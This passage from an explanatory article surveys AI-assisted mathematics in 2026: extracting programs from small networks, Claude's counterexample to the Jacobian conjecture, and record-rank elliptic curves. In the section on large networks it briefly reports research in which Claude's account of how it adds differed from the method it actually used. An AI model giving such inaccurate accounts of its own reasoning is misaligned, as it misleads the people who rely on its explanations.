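3. **Finding the states.** It collects the hidden states from many runs and looks for a pattern in them. If they fall on evenly spaced points, they stand for whole numbers. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. If they form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, they stand for one, two or three bits.
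4. **Finding the formulas.** MIPS now has a table of how each state and input lead to the next state and the output. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them in a Python loop.

In one task, the network had to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. Its hidden states formed four clusters, so they encoded two bits. MIPS produced a program that, with clearer variable names, does this at each step:

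```
output = carry ^ x ^ y          # 1 if an odd number of the three are 1
carry  = carry + x + y > 1      # 1 if at least two of them are 1
```

The program uses the method of carrying that children learn at school, but in base 2. Nobody had built this method into the network. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers, including ones much longer than the ten-digit numbers in training.

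The researchers tested MIPS on 62 small tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or checking whether brackets balance. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 Turbo example lists and asked it for a formula and then a program, with three attempts per task. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

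These totals aren't a fair comparison, and Michaud and colleagues didn't intend one. They had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Their networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps, while GPT-4 Turbo saw only the lists in its prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's score also involved some luck, since it found programs for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the last two or three. The comparison still shows that reading a network's weights can produce programs that a language model of early 2024 didn't find from examples.

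The simplification stage affected how useful the programs were. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without that stage produced a program with five variables, which started at values such as 198, −11 and 483 and were mixed together at every step. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs compute the sums, but only the simplified one shows how to change the code to add the last six numbers instead.

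MIPS failed when a network's states were too noisy to sort into whole numbers, or when the network tracked a continuous quantity. For example, it solved none of the tasks that involved finding the most common number in a list. MIPS is also limited by computation, because it tries every possible matching to decide which cluster stands for which combination of bits. Four clusters have 24 possible matchings and eight have 40,320, but sixteen, the number needed for just four bits, have about 21 trillion.

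### The zeta map: reading an algorithm from a transformer

MIPS looks for whole numbers and bits because its designers expected to find them. In another case, mathematicians examined a small transformer themselves and derived an algorithm they could prove correct.

The network worked on *Dyck words*. A Dyck word is a list of equally many 1s and 0s in which no opening stretch has more 0s than 1s. If you read 1 as a step up and 0 as a step to the right, the word draws a staircase that never goes below the diagonal. The *level* after each step is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. Here is a word with five of each, which appears in Huang (2026), *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, the slides of a talk:

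| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The *zeta map* turns each Dyck word into another of the same length, and no two words give the same result. Mathematicians use it to explain why two different ways of counting Dyck words lead to the same formula.

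A standard recipe for the zeta map starts from the *area sequence*, which lists the level just before each 1. For this word it is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. You scan the sequence several times from right to left. On the pass for k, you write 1 for every entry equal to k − 1 and 0 for every entry equal to k. The pass for k = 2 gives 11, the pass for k = 1 gives 10011 and the pass for k = 0 gives 000, so the result is 1110011000. (This version reads the result backwards and swaps its 1s and 0s compared with the original definition. It is the version the researchers used for training.)

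In *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025) first found that large transformers could learn the map. They then cut the network down to one encoder layer to read the input, one decoder layer to write the output, and a single *attention head*, the part that selects which positions to draw information from. They used the 742,900 Dyck words with thirteen 1s, and the smaller network, with 339,716 parameters, reached 100% accuracy in several separate training runs.

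With a single attention head, the researchers could follow which input positions the decoder drew on as it wrote each digit. The decoder started with positions at the highest levels, then often moved one place to the right along a run of 0s, and it almost ignored the 1s. When the researchers blocked all attention from the decoder to the 1s, accuracy fell by only 1.5%. A later account, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026), added that a linear formula could recover each position's level from the encoder's activity with 84% accuracy.

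They used these clues to write an algorithm called the *scaffolding map*. It begins at the *peaks*, where a 1 comes just before a 0, and works down one level at a time. At each level it reads the digits at its current positions from right to left. One marker then moves left from every peak through the 1s and another moves right through the 0s, one place per level.

In the example, the highest peaks are at positions 6 and 4, which give 11. At the next level, the markers have reached 7, 5 and 3, and there are new peaks at 9 and 1. From right to left, these five positions give 10011. The last three positions give 000, and the result is 1110011000 again.

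The algorithm has a shorter description. Every digit belongs to a run of 1s that climbs to a peak or a run of 0s that descends from one, and the level changes by 1 at each step. A marker therefore reaches a position exactly when the algorithm arrives at that position's level. So you can forget the markers and simply sort the positions, highest level first, with ties from right to left:

```
def scaffolding(word):
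    level, steps = 0, []
    for i, digit in enumerate(word):
        level += 1 if digit == 1 else -1
        steps.append((-level, -i, digit))
    return [digit for _, _, digit in sorted(steps)]
```

In this form, the algorithm closely resembles the *sweep maps* that mathematicians already used for the same purpose, which also read a word level by level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance in the 2025 paper and present the map as a new description of a known function. The algorithm is new in that it came from a trained model, but it computes nothing that existing software couldn't, since that software had produced the training data.

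The network handles words with thirteen 1s, the kind it trained on, but Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm works for every length. Their proof pairs each digit of the word with an entry of the area sequence and shows that the two recipes read those entries in the same order. Anyone can run the algorithm and check the proof without the network.

The algorithm differs somewhat from the network's own method, though, which the researchers call "fuzzy". The linear formula recovers the levels only 84% of the time, although the network's answers are always right, and the decoder barely uses the 1s, which the written algorithm visits one by one. People turned an approximate pattern into an exact procedure and then proved that the procedure is correct. Their proof doesn't depend on how accurately they interpreted the network.

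### Why large networks are harder

Several conditions made these extractions easier. The inputs were short lists of digits, and the researchers knew the true rule, could generate unlimited right answers, and could shrink each network until it had little capacity for anything except the task. Levels were also already familiar from work on Dyck words, so a mathematician who saw that attention was concentrated on the highest points had a good idea of what to test.

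Small size alone doesn't guarantee that a network will neatly match an expected method. Huang's talk lists cases in which other researchers found no such match, including small networks for balanced brackets whose attention looked almost random. Networks trained on clock-style arithmetic sometimes learned unfamiliar variants of the expected method. Huang and colleagues note that even the same small design can reach different internal solutions from different random starting points.

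Sometimes there may be no general rule to extract. Huang describes a network trained on elliptic curves, a kind of equation that comes with one whole number for each prime. Given these numbers for the primes below 97, the network predicted the number for 97. It was right about half the time, compared with about one time in forty for random guessing, and its main difficulty was getting the sign right.

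Number theorists suggested a plausible reason. Many curves in the collection were closely related, with numbers that differed only in sign. The network may have memorized a relative of each curve and guessed the sign, which would make it right about half the time. Someone who looked only at the score could have mistaken this for a discovery about primes.

For large language models, the evidence is thin. MIPS comfortably handles networks with at most a few dozen hidden numbers, and the MIPS paper leaves transformers and larger networks to future work. Liu and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that extracting clean laws from large general-purpose networks remained a challenge. Huang cites Anthropic research in which Claude appeared to do mental arithmetic in a complicated way internally, but its explanation described a different method that was familiar and sound.

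If Claude's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it really uses, the explanation may mislead you about how Claude will behave on sums it hasn't seen, because its mistakes will come from that method. But if you only want a program that adds, you can test the explanation as a program and ignore its origin. Knuth, for example, proved Claude's cycle rule without knowing anything about Claude's weights.

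The same question comes up with brains. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues adapted FunSearch to write short programs that predict the choices of three species in a learning task. The programs did better than the best existing models. That is enough for predicting choices, but the programs are only hypotheses about how the animals decide, and better predictions alone can't confirm them, as the orbit networks show.

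## The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that had been open since 1939. The counterexample, which Claude Fable 5 had found, consists of three short polynomials. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm it in seconds. Mathematicians took a few days longer to explain why the polynomials work, and it is still unclear how Claude found them.

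### The conjecture

A polynomial map in two variables takes a point (x, y) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x and y. One example is (x, y + x²), and another polynomial map, (x, y − x²), undoes it. No map undoes (x, y²), because it sends (x, y) and (x, −y) to the same point.

A map's *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from its partial derivatives, is the factor by which the map scales area or volume near each point, with a minus sign if the map produces a mirror image. For (x, y²) it is 2y, which is zero along the line y = 0, where the plane folds over. For (x, y + x²) it is 1 everywhere.

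If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, the Jacobian determinants of the two maps multiply to 1 at matching points, so neither is ever zero. Mathematicians study the problem with complex numbers, where every non-constant polynomial is zero somewhere. The determinant of an invertible map must therefore be a non-zero constant.

The conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. It is usually named after Ott-Heinrich Keller, who raised it in 1939, but *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces the statement back to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it more intuitively in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A non-zero determinant means that you can undo the map near any given point, and the conjecture is that you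 can then undo it everywhere at once.

### The map and its check

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

You can check the points by hand. At the second one, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of its image is −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third point is the second with the signs of x and y reversed. It has the same image, because reversing those signs doesn't change the first coordinate of the image and only reverses the signs of the other two, which are 0.

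The determinant is tedious by hand but takes a few lines of Python with the SymPy algebra library:

```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
F = Matrix([(1+x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1+x*y)*(4+3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*(1+x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4+3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program computes the nine partial derivatives and expands the determinant of the matrix they form. All the terms containing x, y or z cancel, and it prints −2. The blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* does the same calculation in Mathematica.

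Formal proofs followed almost immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* and noted that Lean versions had appeared the same day. Formal proofs add less assurance here than they would for a long argument, because many independent programs can do the same algebra.

The constant determinant and the factorization of the third coordinate as x(2 − 3xy − x²z) are enough to refute the conjecture without the three points. If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting the inverse into that coordinate would give a single variable, which isn't a product of two non-constant polynomials. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged also refutes the conjecture for every number of variables above three.

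### Why the formula works

Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wasn't satisfied with a correct formula. "It would be nice to be able to tell a story," he told Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

The formula looks arbitrary. Tao points out that the Jacobian determinant of a general map of degree 7 can have 1,329 coefficients of non-constant terms, all of which must be zero. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

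A story arrived the next day, when Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation that he had also found with AI. Tao's post of 21 July retells it with as little advanced geometry as possible. It starts from multiplying polynomials. Take a linear and a quadratic polynomial in two new variables, s and t:

L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et²

Their product LQ is a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. So three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic.

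The three pairs can't run into each other, though. If you change L and Q slightly, the factors of the product change only slightly, and you can still tell which of them came from L, provided L wasn't also a factor of Q. Tao guarantees this by requiring that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1,

because the left side is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor. The condition also fixes the scale. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged but doubles the left side, so only one of those pairs is allowed. Multiplication is now a map that you can undo near any point but not everywhere.

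The remaining step is to turn this into a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. A second condition, ad + bc = 1, fixes the s²t coefficient of the cubic at 1. Five numbers with two conditions leave three free dimensions, and the cubic has three free coefficients. But the allowed pairs form a curved set in five-dimensional space, and the conjecture concerns only flat space. The argument therefore needs polynomial formulas that convert every allowed pair into three unrestricted numbers, and others that convert those numbers back into the pair.

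Such formulas exist, and Tao calls this the miracle. If a isn't zero, the two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c, so b and c are free. If a is zero, the conditions become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c must both be 1, and d and e are free. Either way, two numbers are free for each value of a, just as two coordinates are free on each flat slice of ordinary space. Tao then writes out formulas that join the slices smoothly.

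In Alpöge's variables, L is xs + (1 + xy)t, which is where all the factors of 1 + xy come from. The map's three coordinates are the t³ coefficient of LQ, twice the st² coefficient and twice the s³ coefficient. The point (−1/4, 0, 0) therefore stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Working out L and Q at the three points shows that each point picks a different factor:

| Point | L | Q |
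|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

Cubics with a repeated factor show how this is possible. For s²t, L can't be s, because Q would then also have s as a factor. So L must be t, and only one point maps to the corresponding target, (0, 0, 0).

Multiplying x by a number k, dividing y by k and dividing z by k² shows where the other two points went. This leaves xy and x²z unchanged, and it divides the map's first output coordinate by k² and the second by k, and multiplies the third by k. With k = 10, the second and third points in the table become (10, −0.15, 0.065) and (−10, 0.15, 0.065), and both go to (−0.0025, 0, 0). As k grows, this target approaches (0, 0, 0), while the two points move off to infinity in opposite directions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater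 than two* (Gao, 2026) identifies this as the loophole, because the determinant condition prevents two points from merging but doesn't prevent them from moving off to infinity.

### From one map to infinite families

Tao's account explains one map and doesn't try to produce others. The infinite families came from a second picture, which uses tangent lines.

From a point outside a parabola, you can draw two tangents, or lines that touch the curve. The curve behind Alpöge's map is a cubic with a sharp point called a cusp, and you can draw three tangents to it from a typical point of the complex plane. If you choose a point on the curve and a distance to move along its tangent, you reach a point of the plane. Three different choices lead to a typical point, one for each tangent through it. Gao credits this picture to David Speyer, who published it on 23 July.

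This map has the wrong determinant, since it is proportional to the distance moved, γ, and so is zero on the curve itself. The remedy is to bring in a third variable, then multiply and divide the coordinates by factors that cancel γ. The divisions have to come out exactly, or the result isn't a polynomial. In Alpöge's map, for example, the second coordinate is

(−3γu² + 4u + 2)/x, where u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z.

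At x = 0, u is 1 and γ is 2, so the top line is −6 + 4 + 2 = 0. Every term in it therefore contains x, and the division is exact.

Curves of higher degree also work. A. Gallagher had already given a general rule on 20 July, one day after Alpöge's post. For every whole number d of 3 or more, it gives an explicit map that sends d points to a typical target.

Gao's own method replaces the curve with surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues. The paper gives five examples, in three, four and five dimensions, in which between 4 and 12 points map to a typical target point. Gao proves that several of the higher-dimensional examples are new, meaning that no change of variables turns them into a counterexample in fewer dimensions with unchanged coordinates added. The method isn't a rule that always produces a counterexample, because each example requires solving a system of conditions that may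 not have a solution.

Gao had the main idea, according to the paper's disclosure, but Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, and OpenAI's Codex helped with the later review and some of the results. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. So these papers don't show how far people could have got without AI.

Tao had no completely satisfying geometric reason why his set of pairs turns out to be ordinary space. Fixing a different combination of the cubic's coefficients can give a set that is not ordinary space. In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space*, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) proved, without using AI, a general theorem about when spaces of this kind are ordinary n-dimensional space. Applied to Tao's construction, the theorem picks out exactly the type of condition he used.

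### The two-variable case

None of this helps with the two-variable case, which is still open. The obvious smaller version of Tao's construction, which splits a quadratic into two linear factors, would give a map that sends two points to each typical target. An older theorem of Andrew Campbell rules out any counterexample of that kind.

Gao cites T. T. Moh's proof that no two-variable counterexample has degree 100 or less, whereas the three-variable counterexample has degree 7. A 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus also rules out two-variable counterexamples in which either coordinate has prime degree.

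Vasiu (2026) proves in *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* that the conjecture does hold for certain maps that first place the space inside one with an extra dimension and then drop a coordinate.

### Search or derivation?

Claude kept a log of its failures when it worked on Knuth's cycle problem, but no comparable record of the Jacobian session is public. Alpöge named Mathew as the source of the question and Claude as the source of the map, but he didn't reply when Fortune asked for comment. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wrote the standard book on it, said in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example.

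So we can't tell how much of the result came from wide search and how much from derivation. Claude may have tried thousands of candidate forms with a computer algebra program, or it may have reasoned its way to a geometric picture like Jiang's and then written out the coordinates. We also don't know how many sessions failed first or what Alpöge put in the prompt.

People have tried to fill the gap by getting models to find the map again. A programmer who posts as SonOfLilit gave one copy of Claude Fable the answer and asked it to write hints that didn't reveal it. A second copy then tried to reach the answer from the hints. If it failed, the first copy added hints, and if it succeeded too easily, the first copy took some away. According to SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the important hints were these:

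- Work in three variables, not two.
- Look for a map that sends three points to each target, not two.
- Ignore the standard simplified forms of the problem.
- Combine two maps whose determinants are x and a constant divided by x, so that the x cancels.

This route led to the map, but the hints contain most of the discovery, and the last one almost describes the construction. SonOfLilit, who isn't a mathematician, stopped before finding out how many of the hints Claude needed.

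OpenAI's Codex has also reached essentially the same map in a run without web search. Turning off web search stops a model from looking up the formula, but the request can still contain hints. Before July, nobody could tell a model that the conjecture was false or that three variables were enough for a counterexample. Even if someone who knows that a counterexample exists only asks for one, the model may persist longer than it would if asked by someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true.

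### How hindsight shrinks the search

Some people concluded that mathematicians had missed the counterexample only because they lacked the patience to look for it. The best evidence for this is a short paper, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, in which van den Essen (2026) derives the counterexample using nothing harder than partial derivatives and simple equations.

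Van den Essen begins with x + x²y, the simplest polynomial that factors although its partial derivatives are never all zero together. Magnus's theorem rules this polynomial out of any two-variable counterexample because its degree is 3. Van den Essen therefore tries x + x²y + x³z as the third coordinate of a map in three variables, and assumes that the other two are linear in z. The Jacobian determinant is then quadratic in z. Setting its z² coefficient to zero suggests a form for parts of the map, with one polynomial u still to choose. With the simplest choice again, the z coefficient leads to u = 1 + λxy for some number λ. The last coefficient gives 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

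Every step is elementary, and at each one van den Essen makes what he calls the simplest and most likely choice. But he already knew the counterexample, and that helped him choose. He started from x + x²y because a former student, Stefan Maubach, had noticed that Alpöge's third coordinate factors. Van den Essen also admits that extending x + x²y to three variables had at first seemed "too much to hope for." Had he not known the counterexample, he would have had good reason to stop there.

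Such choices make the problem much smaller. Suppose a map has the symmetry described earlier, in which multiplying x by k goes with dividing y by k and z by k². Suppose also that its coordinates have degrees of at most 7, 6 and 4, and contain z only to the first power. Then only 16 coefficients are left to choose, and all 16 appear in Alpöge's map. The determinant can involve only xy and x²z, so at most 18 of its coefficients have to vanish, compared with the 1,329 that Tao counted.

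A computer could perhaps have solved the eighteen equations in sixteen unknowns in an afternoon. But the problem is that small only after someone has chosen the number of variables, the symmetry, the degrees and the role of z, and before July nobody knew that any combination would give a counterexample. The equations also have solutions that are not counterexamples, such as (z + 4y², y, 2x), which has determinant −2 and a polynomial inverse. A search that returned a hundred of these would have looked like more evidence for the conjecture.

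Borisov (2020) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Projective geometry approach to Jacobian Conjecture*, that the conjecture was quite possibly false, especially in higher dimensions, although he had spent more than ten years on dimension two. So it is also untrue that everybody believed the conjecture and therefore never looked for a counterexample.

The known simplifications may also have misled people. Mathematicians had proved that it was enough to settle the conjecture for maps of degree 3 in every number of variables. This reduction makes sense for someone seeking a proof, but it can replace a small counterexample of degree 7 in three variables with a much larger one of degree 3 in many variables, which nobody would find by chance.

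The patience argument is therefore right about the last step but probably wrong about the earlier ones. Even if Claude mostly searched, it or Alpöge had to choose a family of maps small enough to search, which experts hadn't managed in 87 years. Others think Claude's reasoning must have been impressive in itself. They may well be right, but nobody can judge the reasoning because it is unpublished.

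Daniel Litt, a mathematician who joined the early online effort to explain the map, has a different reservation, which is that the result may not lead to much further mathematics. A counterexample settles the question, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed new methods that people could use on other problems. Most of the follow-up work so far fits his view, since it explains the same map or gives further counterexamples.

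Van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem applies to spaces unrelated to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample also disproves the Dixmier conjecture, a statement about algebras of differential operators, for three or more variables. Mathematicians had already shown that the Dixmier conjecture would imply the Jacobian conjecture.

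## Wide searches over curves, symmetry groups and lists of open problems

We don't know how much searching went into the Jacobian counterexample. In some other parts of mathematics, people search openly for years because nobody has a formula for the answer. People used language models in several of these searches in 2026. Most of the results are easy to check, but few of them are rules.

### What the rank of a curve measures

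An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are fixed fractions or whole numbers. Number theorists look for its *rational points*, the solutions where x and y are both fractions or whole numbers. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point on y² = x³ − 2, since 25 = 27 − 2.

You can make new rational points from old ones. The tangent to this curve at (3, 5) has slope 27/10 and meets the curve again at the rational point (129/100, 383/1000). If you keep drawing lines through the points you have and reflecting the new ones in the x-axis, you get infinitely many. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) uses this curve as an example, and every rational point on it comes from (3, 5) in this way.

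On other curves one starting point isn't enough. The *rank* is the number of independent starting points you need, where independent means that you can't reach any of them from the others. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1. High ranks are very rare, and nobody knows whether they have a limit. These are the latest records:

| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24 | Martin and McMillen |
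| May 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| by 17 October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

### Four steps to a record

The modern search has four steps and goes back to Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard. In the mid-2000s he was studying *K3 surfaces*, which you can sometimes slice into infinitely many elliptic curves, one for each value of a number t.

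**Choosing a family.** Elkies found a K3 surface that can be sliced into a family of elliptic curves, one for each value of t, with 17 points whose coordinates are formulas in t. Each fraction t gives an elliptic curve and 17 rational points on it, and these points are independent for all but finitely many values of t. So nearly every curve in the family has rank at least 17 before any search begins. Elkies (2026) gives the formulas in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* and notes that no K3 surface can give a family of rank higher than 17 over the rational numbers.

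**A quick test filters the candidates.** Calculating the rank of even one such curve is hard, and nobody can do it for millions, so searchers use a shortcut that Elkies and Klagsbrun (2020), in *New rank records for elliptic curves with rational torsion*, call the Mestre–Nagao heuristic. It counts the solutions of the equation modulo many small primes. For the prime 7, there are only 49 pairs (x, y) to try, and the average over all curves is 7 solutions. Curves with many independent rational points tend to have more solutions than average across many primes. High counts don't prove that a curve has high rank, but they help searchers choose which curves to examine.

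A program searches the few curves that pass for rational points beyond the 17 that the family provides. At t = −9529/5471, Elkies found enough to bring the total to 28.

You can prove that the points are independent by using their *heights*. The height of a rational point roughly measures how many digits its coordinates have. From the heights you can calculate a number for each pair of points and put these numbers in a square table. The determinant of the table is zero exactly when the points are dependent. For example, suppose the two points are (3, 5), with height h, and the point you get by doubling it. Doubling multiplies the height by 4, and the table has h and 2h in its first row and 2h and 4h in its second. The determinant is h × 4h − 2h × 2h = 0, as expected, because the second point is a multiple of the first. For the rank-31 curve, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*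 page gives a determinant of about 5.5 × 10^39, which is far too large to be mistaken for zero.

Raising the record rank from 28 to 29 took eighteen years and came mostly from improving the first two steps. Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* reports that Zev Klagsbrun wrote a faster filter that could go through tens of trillions of curves, compared with the millions Elkies had managed. This still didn't beat 28 in the old family. The same surface could be sliced in hundreds of other ways, most of them unpromising, and Elkies and Klagsbrun accidentally came across a second one with a guaranteed rank of 17. They found 12 more points on one of its curves, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024).

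### Which step AI changed

The rank-30 curve appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August 2026, and the rank-31 curve followed three days later. The leaderboard credits the rank-31 curve to Claude, Ava Howell and Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample a month before. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Howell and Alpöge, who both know the field well, used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt.

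AI didn't change the last step, since independence is still proved by the same calculation. The evidence about the other three steps is indirect. On 25 August, Elkies wrote that Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method, and that he had checked that neither curve belonged to his 2006 family. In October, Lozano-Robledo complained in a video, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that someone else had to reverse-engineer Claude's examples to show that they exploited work by Elkies and Klagsbrun.

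Both can be true, because the rank-29 curve also came from the 2006 surface but from a different slicing, and Claude could have used yet another slicing or applied the same approach to another surface. If Lozano-Robledo is right, Claude probably chose well among known kinds of family and ran the filter and the point search well, but did not have a new idea about where high ranks come from. Epoch AI, a research institute, had put the problem on a list of open challenges for AI. It hoped, in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, that a solution would come from "a useful new idea", but that does not seem to have happened.

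Claude may not have been the first to find a curve of rank 30. Elkies calls Claude's curve the first *published* one of that rank. Costa and Lozano-Robledo list another, by Elkies and Klagsbrun, with the date 2025. If that date is correct, Elkies and Klagsbrun found theirs at least seven months before Claude did but didn't publish it.

Still, going from rank 30 to 31 in three days is very fast for this subject. Ritik Jain and Samuel Li soon found several more curves of rank at least 31, and then Li, Elkies and Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 32. Andrej Dujella, who has long kept the list of records, gives that curve and its 32 points in *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) and credits all three.

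### Why a record doesn't lead to the next one

A curve with a list of independent points is a good certificate because a program can check it. Epoch AI asked for a file containing five whole numbers that define the curve, and 30 x-coordinates. A program computes each y, rejects the file if any y is irrational, and tests whether the points are independent.

The certificate's 32 independent points show that the rank is at least 32, but they can't rule out a higher rank. Costa and Lozano-Robledo state that the rank is exactly 32 if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture both hold.

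The list also doesn't indicate where to find a curve of rank 33. Elkies, for example, published the rank-28 curve in 2006 but not the equation of the surface for his family of curves. The equation's coefficients run to about 800 digits, and the x-coordinates of the 17 points add more than 1,200. He thought a determined reader could reconstruct the equation from his lecture notes, with difficulty, but he expected that the record curves would probably help only in checking it, not in finding it.

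To Elkies's surprise, nobody he knew of solved this puzzle for almost twenty years. In August 2026, the day before the rank-30 curve appeared, Michael Rubinstein sent him an equation he had found with the help of Claude and Grok, and showed that the curves of rank 27 and 28 were in the family. Rubinstein and the models had recovered a rule, and the published curves confirmed it. This may be more useful than another record, because anyone can now put a value of t into Elkies's formulas and get a curve with 17 points.

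A rule would also matter more than individual records for the question of whether ranks are bounded. *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion*, by Elkies and Klagsbrun, summarizes several mathematical models, all of which predict that only a finite number of curves have a rank above 21. Ranks of 30, 31 and 32 don't contradict this, because the prediction allows any finite number of exceptions. An infinite family with rank at least 22 would refute it, but the best anyone has proved is that infinitely many curves have rank at least 19. Elkies announced that result in 2006 and didn't publish the proof until this August.

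### Twenty-five thousand symmetry groups

The *inverse Galois problem* has many separate cases, and in September 2026 people finished a large batch of them.

Every polynomial has a *Galois group*, the set of ways to rearrange its roots that keep every true equation between them with rational coefficients true. The roots of x² + 1 are i and −i. Swapping them keeps all such equations true, so the group has two members, the swap and doing nothing. Known algorithms find the group of any polynomial. The inverse problem is to find a polynomial with a given group.

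For example, if a cubic with rational coefficients has no rational root, its symmetry group consists of either all six rearrangements of the three roots or only the three that rotate them. For x³ + px + q, the group has three members if −4p³ − 27q² is a perfect square and six otherwise. This value is 81 for x³ − 3x + 1, so its group has three members, and −108 for x³ − 2, so its group has six. Anyone can confirm both examples with a line of arithmetic.

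Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that amateurs and mathematicians raced to find all 25,000 cases of one such problem. The number is almost certainly a count of the transitive groups on 24 roots, meaning groups that can carry any root to any other, since there are exactly 25,000 of them. If so, solving each case means finding a polynomial of degree 24 with one particular group, and the polynomial is the certificate. Checking it takes more than a line of arithmetic, but ordinary algebra software can do it.

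No general method seems to have come out of the race. A full table for 24 roots doesn't supply a polynomial for 25, and for 32 roots there are 2,801,324 groups. Compare this with the cubics, where a rule does exist. For every whole number a, the polynomial

x³ − ax² − (a + 3)x − 1

has the three-member group. Its only possible rational roots are 1 and −1, and neither works, while the quantity that has to be a square comes out as (a² + 3a + 9)². That is an infinite supply with a two-line proof.

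The table is useful even when a theorem guarantees that a polynomial exists. Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1950s that every group in a very large class, the solvable groups, is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. Many of the 25,000 groups are solvable, so their polynomials were known to exist, but anyone who wanted to work with one still had to find it.

In the 1980s, mathematicians had found polynomials for 25 of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. The exception was M₂₃, a group of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. It was the most famous single case, and mathematicians didn't know whether a polynomial for it existed. Rachel Pries of Colorado State University proposed the inverse Galois problem at a May 2026 workshop whose organizers wanted questions suited to AI. Six participants who had never worked together used AI to search combinations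 of symmetries in M₂₃ and solved the case in less than three months. Kyu-Hwan Lee, one of the six, said that such an efficient search wasn't really possible five years ago.

This search was narrower than the race, and the people had more influence on its direction, but both produced answers for particular groups.

### Searching over problems instead of objects

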